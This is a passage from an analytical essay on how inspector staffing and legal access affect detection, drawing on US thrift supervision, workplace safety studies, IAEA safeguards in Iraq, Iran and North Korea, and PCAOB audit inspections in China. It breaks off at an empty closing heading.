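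Enforcement actions thus rose by less than examinations did, as one would expect if each additional visit finds a little less than the one before. The comparison is rough, because two years without supervision had left more for the outside staff to find and a criminal referral is more serious than most enforcement orders. The change in behaviour is clearer, as the extra risk-taking stopped when the outside staff arrived, even though they did not already know the institutions.

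Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the affected region were about three times as likely to have been below the legal minimum of capital a year earlier. The data do not show whether the office had missed these cases or had noticed them but lacked the staff to act. The researchers roughly estimate that the extra risk led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same conclusions about risk, failures and their cost.

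Much of the risky lending was legal, so the study is better evidence about what supervision prevents than about how many violations it catches. Other research on banks is mixed. Kandrac and Schlusche note that a team led by Sumit Agarwal found no relationship between the number of examiners and regulators' leniency. In the earlier draft, they also cite Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu, who compared banks on either side of a legal threshold for examination frequency and found that those examined more often had fewer loan losses.

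Different starting points explain much of the contrast with Gujarat. The Pollution Control Board was already visiting its worst suspects often, and the trial added visits mainly to other factories. The Dallas office went from providing ordinary supervision to almost none, so even the most obvious offenders escaped it. The thrifts were also used to regular contact with supervisors and would almost certainly have noticed when the visits stopped, whereas a factory inspected once a year may not notice for a long time that the rate has doubled.

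Recovery was also slow. Replacement supervisors had to be recruited and trained, and a federal order to cut staff, issued a few months after the move, discouraged further hiring. Examinations did not return to their old level until 1986. An inspectorate can lose capacity within weeks of a budget cut and may need two years or more to regain it after the budget is restored.

### More visits, longer visits and the threat of a visit

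Researchers have asked whether inspection works more often in workplace safety than in any other field. In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) reviewed 23 studies for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. They concluded that longer and more frequent inspections "probably do not result in more compliance".

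Little evidence supports that sentence, although it seems to be a decisive argument against hiring more inspectors. Only two of the studies measured compliance as the chance that a firm had no violations, one in woodworking and one among large construction firms. One comparison was between a firm's sixth inspection and its later ones. A firm that has already had six inspections is much like the dirtiest plants in Gujarat, and few people would expect another visit to change it much. First inspections, follow-up visits and visits after a complaint or an accident were associated with higher compliance than the average inspection.

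Compliance is also hard to measure, because inspectors themselves record it and an inspector who stays longer has more time to find violations. If longer visits improved behaviour and also caught more of the remaining violations, the two effects could cancel out in the data. The studies of violations also covered only visits that firms knew about in advance. In interviews covered by the review, workers doubted that inspections were effective, because inspections were rare and employers could fix problems temporarily before the inspector came.

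The evidence on injuries avoids some of these difficulties. In a randomised Canadian trial with about 1,400 workplaces, the injury rate over the following 21 months was 4 percent higher in inspected workplaces than in others, but the range of uncertainty was from 10 percent lower to 21 percent higher. In an American comparison of 818 mostly small firms, the injury rate in inspected firms was almost the same as in the others at first, 13 percent lower after two years, which could have been chance, and 23 percent lower after four. Neither group of workplaces had been inspected in the two years before the study. If these results are right, inspecting a workplace that has not been inspected recently can reduce injuries, but an evaluation that stops after a year or two may miss the effect. Heyes worried about the opposite pattern, in which firms take more care at first and then slip back.

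Mischke and colleagues rated the evidence as low or very low quality and said that better studies could easily change their conclusions. Inspectors chose which workplaces to visit in most of the studies and could influence the choice even in the randomised trials, so the inspected workplaces may have been more dangerous to begin with.

More recent reviews are more favourable. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* covers two reviews that pooled the results of earlier studies, and both generally found an effect. In one of them, by Andersen and colleagues, inspections were associated with 35 percent lower odds of breaking the rules (uncertainty range 17 to 50 percent). If 40 percent of uninspected firms broke the rules, this would mean about 30 percent of inspected ones did. The odds of a compensation claim were only 4 percent lower. Inspections may therefore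 improve compliance much more than they reduce harm, perhaps because many injuries do not result from violations an inspector could have seen.

These figures compare inspection with no inspection. An established inspectorate needs to know how much a third or fourth visit adds before it hires, and the figures provide little evidence of that.

Hiring more inspectors could also make firms comply for fear of a visit, even if none takes place, but the evidence for this is weak. A review summarised in ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of them does. Similarly, firms in Telle's experiment in Norway responded to an audit but showed no detectable response to an announcement of more audits. Mischke and colleagues call the effect of penalties uncertain, so the "strong" rating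 reported in the magazine may partly reflect more lenient grading of studies.

If the threat of inspection does little, new inspectors help only in the places they visit. Suppose inspectors visit 5 percent of workplaces a year and each visit reduces injuries there by 10 percent. Injuries across all workplaces then fall by 0.5 percent. Doubling the staff adds another 0.5 percent, which is too small to see in a national injury count even if every visit worked as intended. The benefit would accumulate if the effect of a visit lasted several years, as the American comparison suggests it might.

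### The IAEA's inspection days

No one has randomised the number of inspectors in arms control, and the best available measure of capacity is workload. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 calendar days in the field, an average of about 11 for each facility or location. They carried out over 3,000 field verifications, or a little over two per facility or location. If those days were spread evenly over the year, only about 38 inspectors would be in the field at any one time, and some of them would be travelling or resting.

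Sites vary widely around the average, since a plant that handles plutonium in bulk needs far more inspection than a research laboratory with a few grams of uranium. But the average is well below the legal limit of 50 person-days of routine inspection for a reactor, so the agency could probably make more visits to many sites within its existing powers. It may not need to, since a site with few inspection days may already meet the agency's target for detection probability.

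Extra inspection days add little at a site that is already close to its detection target. In the earlier example, where ten of a store's 1,000 containers have been emptied, doubling the checks from 206 to 412 raises the chance of detection only from 90 percent to just over 99 percent.

An inspectorate with a constant staff also becomes less likely to detect violations as the number of items it monitors grows. If the store expands to 1,200 containers and the inspectors still make 206 checks, their chance of finding at least one of the ten empty ones falls from 90 to 85 percent. They need 247 checks to get back to 90 percent, 20 percent more, matching the growth in the store. Better instruments or better sampling can make up part of the difference. Otherwise, the chance of detection gradually falls if the safeguards budget only keeps pace with inflation. The decline would be easy to overlook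 because no one observes that chance directly.

### When is it worth adding staff?

An inspectorate can estimate fairly easily what more staff would find, starting with how long its sites go without a thorough visit. If they go several years, as many thrifts did by 1986, new staff are likely to find a good deal even with no special skill in choosing where to go. If the suspicious sites already receive ten visits a year, as in Gujarat, an eleventh will probably find little.

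Inspectorates can check their targeting by visiting a random sample of sites. If these visits uncover serious violations as often as the visits that inspectors choose, then the inspectors choose no better than chance, and unvisited sites are as likely to yield violations as visited ones. New staff would then find more, and so would the existing staff with better information. If the random visits find much less, it makes sense to let new inspectors follow existing leads and to expect only modest gains from them. In this case, a rule that spreads visits evenly over all sites would waste much of the new staff's time, though legislators may prefer it because it looks fair and limits favouritism.

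Neither check shows whether violations lie beyond the inspectors' legal reach. To find out, an inspectorate can examine violations exposed by accidents, informers or foreign intelligence, and ask whether an inspector could lawfully have gone to the place and seen the evidence. Inspectors can usually do this for unsafe machines on a factory floor, so a lack of visits is a plausible reason for missing them. They could not lawfully have done it for the undeclared nuclear activities that led to the IAEA's reforms in the 1990s, which is why states later agreed to complementary access, the short-notice visits of the Additional Protocol.

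## What happens when inspectors gain wider powers?

Iraq is the best-known case of the undeclared nuclear activities that led to the IAEA's reforms. In the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Less than six months later they had documents proving that Iraq had been developing a nuclear weapon. But the new powers were not the only reason for the discovery, because the inspectors had also gained staff and foreign intelligence, and Iraq had just lost the war.

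### Iraq before the Gulf War

Iraq had accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its declared facilities were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992) reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information about it.

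Much of that work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who led the team one after the other, describe a programme that cost more than three billion dollars and, apart from its centrifuge project, did most of its development work at Tuwaitha.

More visits to the declared buildings would have revealed little of this. Thorne lists eleven sites connected with uranium enrichment and five connected with weapons. Tuwaitha is on both lists, so there were fifteen sites in all, and inspectors had visited only Tuwaitha before the war. In the sampling model's terms, coverage was close to zero. The inspectors may have been very good at checking the declared reactor fuel, which was still intact when they returned in May 1991.

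More frequent inspections might have caught one part of the programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a "crash programme" to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel and build a single bomb. The fuel was inspected only twice a year, so Iraq could have had months to work on it between inspections.

### What the inspectors found in 1991

Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear assets and accept immediate inspections. Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant. Its second declaration listed mostly assets that the IAEA already knew about and left out every site built specially for the weapons programme.

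The IAEA's first inspection team had 35 members, including experienced safeguards staff, enrichment and weapons specialists lent by governments, and experts in unexploded bombs. The mission lasted from 14 to 22 May, or at most 315 person-days, more than six times the yearly limit on routine inspection of a reactor. The team located most of the declared nuclear material but found no proof of a secret programme. Bombing had wrecked the buildings at Tuwaitha, and Iraqi staff had then stripped them, burned records and scattered debris to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

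Intelligence had initially led the inspectors to look for centrifuges. Between the first and second missions, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. Experts who had worked on the American bomb project in the 1940s studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Iraq turned out to have been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had long since abandoned, and the discs were the magnets.

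The second team searched for the magnets. At one military camp Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. Three days later the team arrived at another camp without warning. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July, as pressure grew for tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

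In September the sixth team searched two buildings in central Baghdad, again acting on intelligence. Iraqi officials seized the documents the team found and returned most of them the next morning. They also held the team in a car park for four days. The inspectors still obtained about 1,300 of the programme's 1,574 technical reports, along with a progress report on the design of a weapon. Dillon and Baute estimate that the two unfinished electromagnetic plants would together have produced enough material for about one bomb a year.

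By July 1997 the IAEA had carried out thirty such inspection campaigns. Some later teams were smaller. The twenty-second campaign, in November 1993, had 17 inspectors, who spent two weeks at eight core sites, according to a report on the legal database vLex. From August 1994 the agency also kept a permanent group in Baghdad, which made unannounced visits.

### How much was due to the new powers?

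Extra staff alone explain little of how inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. The first mission was large and had full legal powers, but it still could not prove that the programme existed. Shortages of staff and money mattered more later, when inspectors had to complete their account of the programme and monitor Iraq. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, recalls that the Action Team began with only three professionals and that all but its leader left at the end of 1993, so newcomers had to rebuild the team's knowledge.

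Powers and intelligence are harder to separate, because each was of little use without the other. Dillon and Baute concede that press reports from the late 1980s should have raised suspicion, and they presume that intelligence agencies knew more. Inspectors at that time visited only declared facilities, so nobody followed up the reports on site. In May 1991 inspectors could go anywhere but had little idea where to look. In June they had both the powers and good intelligence, and within weeks they had photographed the convoy. The powers also helped produce the intelligence, since the experts' analysis of Tarmiya relied on pictures the first team had taken inside the site. Governments probably also shared more once a team could act on what they knew.

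Even with nearly unlimited powers, inspectors in 1995 still had two large gaps in their knowledge: how far Iraq had got with the weapon itself, and where its centrifuge project had been based. In August of that year Hussein Kamel, who had supervised all of Iraq's secret weapons programmes, fled the country. The government hurried to disclose information before he could. It revealed the centrifuge site and the crash programme, and handed over a large cache of documents, which it claimed to have just found on his chicken farm. The IAEA later met Kamel in Jordan but learned little more about the nuclear programme from him. On these two questions, inspectors learned more from what Iraq disclosed for fear of Kamel than from four years of inspections. Baute maintains, however, that inspectors had uncovered the broad extent of the programme well before then.

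The resolution entitled the inspectors to meet anyone, but until Kamel left, Iraq tended to offer them only a "spokesperson" for each technical area.

Iraq's defeat made the mandate possible. Dillon and Baute describe the rights of access as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over the non-nuclear inspections in 1999, likewise calls the power to go anywhere at any time an unlikely model for future inspections. The wartime bombing also made detection harder by destroying evidence and giving Iraq an excuse for empty buildings. The case shows what very wide powers can achieve when foreign intelligence and the threat of sanctions support them, but a treaty that states join voluntarily would probably achieve less.

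### The inspections of 2002–03

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. Iraq repeatedly tried to attach conditions to their return in 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that the matter became far more urgent after President Bush addressed the United Nations in September and Congress authorised the use of force.

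By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made 247 inspections at 147 sites in Iraq, about two a day. Its director general told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, also found no sign that Iraq had taken significant steps towards a nuclear weapon after 1991, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

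Inspectors had also found no weapons programme in the 1980s, but that was much weaker evidence because they had looked in so few places. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has a secret programme. If inspectors would find an existing programme only 10 percent of the time, a clean report should lower the observer's estimate to 47 percent. If they would find it 90 percent of the time, the same report should lower it to 9 percent. Wider powers make a clean report more informative, which matters a great deal to a compliant state that wants to be believed.

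The inspectors' capacity had grown as well. The IAEA's Iraq office had more than 20 professionals by December 2002, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq* estimates that UNMOVIC had 100 inspectors, compared with 70 to 80 for its predecessor. While inspectors were absent from Iraq, the IAEA's staff had built databases of Iraqi sites, equipment and personnel. Baute says this preparation enabled them to deal with most governments' concerns quickly, in about three months.

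The years without inspectors are evidence of how much access matters. The IAEA had satellite images and, from 2002, reviewed Iraq's import contracts, while governments had defectors' stories. None of this was enough to establish what was happening inside the country. Baute thinks inspectors on the ground could easily have settled many of the suspicions that built up. The director general had asked for more time to examine the years from 1998 to 2002, but the last round of inspections ended before the inspectors had finished.

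### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA some of the powers it had in Iraq, with the state's consent. Under the model text, a state must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report on its uranium mines. It must also report nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. The IAEA can compare this expanded declaration with satellite images, trade data and scientific publications. For example, a reported order for centrifuge parts would be hard to explain in a country that declares no enrichment.

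Complementary access lets inspectors check the declaration in person. They may ask to see any building on a nuclear site and may take environmental samples at places they choose elsewhere in the country. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already on the site for another inspection. A state that cannot admit them to a place must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, so the right, though strong, is weaker than the one in Resolution 687.

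Baute argues that with such powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because inspectors were already visiting the site and could have asked to see the building next door. The argument is weaker for places such as Tarmiya. Inspectors would have needed a reason to go there, and Iraq, which lied about its nuclear assets in 1991, could have left Tarmiya out of an expanded declaration.

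The IAEA uses complementary access sparingly. In 2018 it accounted for 183 of 3,011 field verifications, or about 6 percent, up from 140 of 2,843 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019). In 2018, 129 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol, so each received about 1.4 such visits on average. The IAEA chooses these visits using what it already knows about the state, so they can find more than the same number of random checks would.

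To decide what to verify, the IAEA examines the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts estimate the time each route would take, using a model of a hidden plant with standard processing times, and sort the routes into those that need up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The shortest routes and the most sensitive materials receive the most verification. The agency looks for undeclared steps on a route by combining complementary access with analysis at its headquarters.

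The agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025 and had to do so within its existing resources. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. Analysts in the office therefore do much of the extra work that wider powers bring, and a count of inspection days does not include their work.

### What inspectors may conclude

The IAEA publishes a conclusion for each state every year, and its legal powers in that state limit how strong the conclusion can be. If a state has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state has both, the agency can reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use, meaning that it found no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared.

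In a state without the Additional Protocol, adding inspectors cannot extend a conclusion about declared nuclear material to cover undeclared material. Even if inspectors measured every declared container, they would still have no adequate basis for ruling out a hidden plant.

The Protocol alone does not guarantee the broader conclusion, because the IAEA must first evaluate everything it knows about the state. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements. In 2018 it drew the conclusion for 70 of 129. The share was 54 percent in both years, although the number of states with both agreements rose by nine. A long evaluation may reflect a shortage of analysts or a state's failure to answer questions, and these totals do not distinguish between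 the two.

The IAEA may also be unable to draw the broader conclusion about a state because inspectors cannot use the powers they have. The European Union regretted that the agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine, where conditions outside the government's control prevent inspectors from verifying some declared material. Their work still supported the narrower conclusion.

### Uranium particles at three places in Iran

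Complementary access has also exposed past violations. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used it to visit three places that Iran had not declared, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. The agency concluded from these and other findings that the three places had belonged to an organised, undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the activities had used undeclared nuclear material. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported these conclusions in June 2025 in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

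Inspectors could not have collected these samples at Iran's declared plants, however often they visited. Staff numbers are also very unlikely to have been decisive, since the agency was making fewer than 200 such visits a year worldwide. It had to choose the right places, have the legal right to take samples there, and have laboratories that could identify microscopic traces. The inspections in Iraq had helped to establish this technique, and Baute ranks it among the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

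However, the first visits came some fifteen years or more after the programme ended. The particles lasted that long even though, as Grossi reported, Iran had tried to clean the sites. A method that detects old traces can deter a state that fears exposure at any time, but it does little to help governments stop a programme while it is running.

The IAEA could not determine from the samples whether the uranium was still outside its control, and Iran either did not answer the agency's questions or gave answers that were not technically credible. Wider access had allowed inspectors to establish that a violation had occurred, but they could not trace the uranium without Iran's cooperation.

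### Auditors beyond the reach of inspectors

No one can observe how the IAEA's history would have gone without the Additional Protocol. Financial auditing allows a closer comparison, because inspectors had the same mandate everywhere but their access varied by country. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must by law inspect every firm that audits companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms, but some governments barred it from inspecting auditors in their countries.

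In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive as a "going concern" and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also engaged in less "earnings management", the adjustment of accounts to make profits look better or steadier. He found no observable difference between the groups before the inspection regime began. Afterwards, the difference appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

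There was no earlier difference, so it is unlikely that the countries that admitted inspectors simply had better auditors all along. But governments chose whether to admit them, and those that did may have introduced other financial reforms in the same years. More warnings also may not mean better audits, because an auditor who expects an inspection has good reason to warn in doubtful cases. The lower level of earnings management is harder to explain this way, because earnings management concerns the accounts themselves.

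Lamoreaux's comparison is also between auditors who face possible inspection and auditors who face none. It shows the value of having some access, but provides little evidence of how much a regulator would gain by widening access it already has.

### The first inspections in China and Hong Kong

For years the Chinese authorities obstructed PCAOB inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in the affected companies' shares if the obstruction continued for three years in a row, later cut to two. According to PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the agreement that followed in August 2022 allowed inspectors to choose firms and audits without consulting the authorities, see complete working papers and interview everyone involved.

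The PCAOB then tested whether the authorities would honour the agreement. It chose audits of the kinds they had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. This is a good test of whether a new power works in practice, since a government can easily show inspectors files it never minded sharing. More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks and received everything they asked for.

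PCAOB inspectors reviewed four audits at each of two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In seven of the eight, they found a deficiency so serious that, in their view, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. These results can be compared with figures from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*, the trade magazine Accounting Today and the PCAOB.

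| Audits inspected | Share with a deficiency |
|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen, 2022 | 4 of 4 |
| PwC Hong Kong, 2022 | 3 of 4 |
| PwC's US firm, 2022 | 9% |
| All audits in the PCAOB's main programme, 2023 | 46% |
| All broker-dealer audits inspected, 2023 | 70% |
| Broker-dealer audits at firms inspected for the first time, 2023 | 90% |

The high rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If each audit independently had a 46 percent chance of a deficiency, seven or more of the eight would have deficiencies only about 2 percent of the time. The true probability is higher because audits at the same firm often share the same faults.

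A high deficiency rate is normal when inspectors visit a firm for the first time. The PCAOB said that the type and number of deficiencies matched other first inspections around the world. The figures for auditors of American broker-dealers show the same pattern, although they count any deficiency and come from a separate programme. The gap between PwC's Hong Kong and US firms may therefore exist largely because inspectors had been visiting the US firm for years. That would still be an effect of access, but one that builds up over repeated inspections, and the gap would be weak evidence about the honesty of auditors in Hong Kong.

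The choice of audits probably also raised the rate. The PCAOB looks for complex and risky audits everywhere, and here it chose only types that the authorities had kept closed. An average audit in China might have done better.

Inspection effort increased along with access. Quartz reported that the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer. If a normal team of 15 people stayed for six weeks, it would provide 90 person-weeks of work, while a team of 30 staying for nine weeks would provide 270. The team spent some of its time on investigations and on testing the agreement itself, but it may still have had time to find problems that an ordinary team would have missed.

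Even with unchanged access, the rate depends on how inspectors work. Deficiencies at the four largest audit firms fell sharply between 2024 and 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that better audits, different inspection methods or a change in the regulator's attitude caused it.

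The figure of seven in eight is therefore a poor measure of how much access improves audits. The case that detection requires access is much stronger. The two firms held 40 percent of the market among mainland Chinese and Hong Kong firms that audit US-listed companies. Before 2022 the PCAOB could not have inspected any of those audits in full, even with three times the staff.

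## What happens when a legal power is refused or never used?

American law required the PCAOB to inspect auditors in China long before the Chinese authorities let its inspectors see complete files. Similarly, Iran has kept IAEA inspectors away from almost every nuclear site since June 2025, although its safeguards agreement with the agency is still in force and the inspectors are ready to travel. Other legal powers achieve little because nobody uses them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member had done so by 2025.

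### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of years of poor cooperation over undeclared nuclear material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, before inspectors could visit the plant, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. A year later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was.

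The attacks hit seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister had written that the country would take "special measures" to protect its material, and Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that Iran must declare any transfer. After the agency withdrew its inspectors, Iran passed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. Grossi insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In August, Iran proposed that the agency request visits to undamaged sites case by case. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that, for the damaged sites, Iran offered a report first and negotiations afterwards.

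Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, and Iran promised a report on the damaged ones "at the earliest possible time". Inspectors then visited four undamaged facilities in Tehran as well as the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where they had already returned in August. According to the IAEA's next quarterly report, Iran had counted eleven inspections by 11 November. None was at a bombed site, and the promised report had not arrived. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular information on Iran's uranium, including its location. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

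In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its work in the country for a second time. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr.

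Inspectors briefly seemed likely to regain access. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. Under it, a final deal could have included diluting the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The Iranian news site Tabnak published the agency's account of these events in Persian, as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

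On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Inspectors went to Bushehr again that month and in October, but Iran refused all other visits. In its 13 November report, quoted by Arab News, the agency stated that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Two days later a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

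### What the agency can no longer verify

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Inspectors now reach only the three at Bushehr, about 14 percent of the list, and none of the four enrichment plants. Governments worry most about the diversion of highly enriched uranium, and the agency now has almost no coverage of that violation. It has the same legal powers over the declared sites as before, and hiring more inspectors would not improve its coverage.

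The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's information and plant records. The stock would contain about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, but by mid-November 2026 its check of the stock was sixteen months overdue.

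None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium. The material may still be in the tunnels, and The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of it remains at one site. Iran may have moved some of it to protect it from bombs, which would break its duty to declare transfers but would not amount to building a weapon. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming That Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful* reports that in October Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. This is mildly reassuring about those plants, but satellite images cannot show what is in a sealed container underground.

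### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran justified the 2025 law by citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and safety concerns, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued, and that they conflicted with its essential security. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said safe access to the bombed sites was impossible. In late November the head of its nuclear organisation argued that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

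Iran's most serious objection is that inspection data could guide further attacks. The Board has asked for the location, quantity and chemical form of Iran's uranium, and an air force planning a strike would want the same information. The United States, which has bombed the sites twice, sits on the Board and receives the agency's reports. An attacker could also learn from an inspection which earlier strikes had failed.

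A smaller dispute shows how sensitive such information is. After an inspection of the underground Fordow enrichment plant in May 2025, inspectors took some pages describing its interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency regretted the oversight, returned the pages within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran called the removal a breach of the safeguards agreement and barred the two inspectors.

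France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply in a joint statement that there is "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They noted in an earlier statement that Iran manages to host inspections when it considers them to be in its interests (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The visits to Bushehr support this. But the reply addresses only the risk to inspectors on the ground, not the risk that their findings would help an attacker, and the likely attackers would be two of the four governments' own allies or forces.

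### Challenge and special inspections

Both the chemical weapons treaty and the IAEA's safeguards agreements contain a power meant for the case in which routine inspection is not enough.

| | Challenge inspection | Special inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive safeguards agreement |
| Who can start it | Any other member state | The IAEA |
| Grounds | Concern about possible non-compliance | The state's information is not adequate for the agency's task |
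| Can the state refuse? | No, but it may shield sensitive items | Its agreement is needed, but the Board can declare access essential and urgent |
| Known use | None by 2025 | Romania in 1992, at its own request; North Korea in 1993, refused |

A challenge inspection begins when a member sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. After the team arrives, the state has up to 108 hours to let it inside the site's perimeter, but inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

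Four and a half days is long enough to remove documents or clean a laboratory, but less likely to be long enough to remove every chemical trace. The power should therefore work better against industrial-scale production than against a small experiment.

Governments have had occasion to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of violating the convention. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, 45 states used the convention's consultation procedure to send Russia formal questions, but none of them asked for a challenge inspection.

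### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and only about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon site, and the isotopes in them indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The samples could not show how much it had separated, but the waste from the process might have. American satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like disguised waste stores.

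In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, claiming they were military. On 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, and in May the council passed a resolution calling on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

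A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production and promised it two power reactors. The agreement also postponed a full investigation of the country's past nuclear activities until much of the reactor construction was complete. It collapsed before construction reached that point, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The agency's ordinary powers had been enough to show that the declaration was false. The agency needed the refused inspection to measure how much North Korea had concealed, and so to estimate whether the country had enough plutonium for a bomb. It easily had the capacity for the inspection, since a small team could have sampled the two waste stores in a few days.

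The episode probably also discouraged later requests. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Some governments urged the agency to request a special inspection, but it never did, and in 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council without one.

### Why governments leave these powers idle

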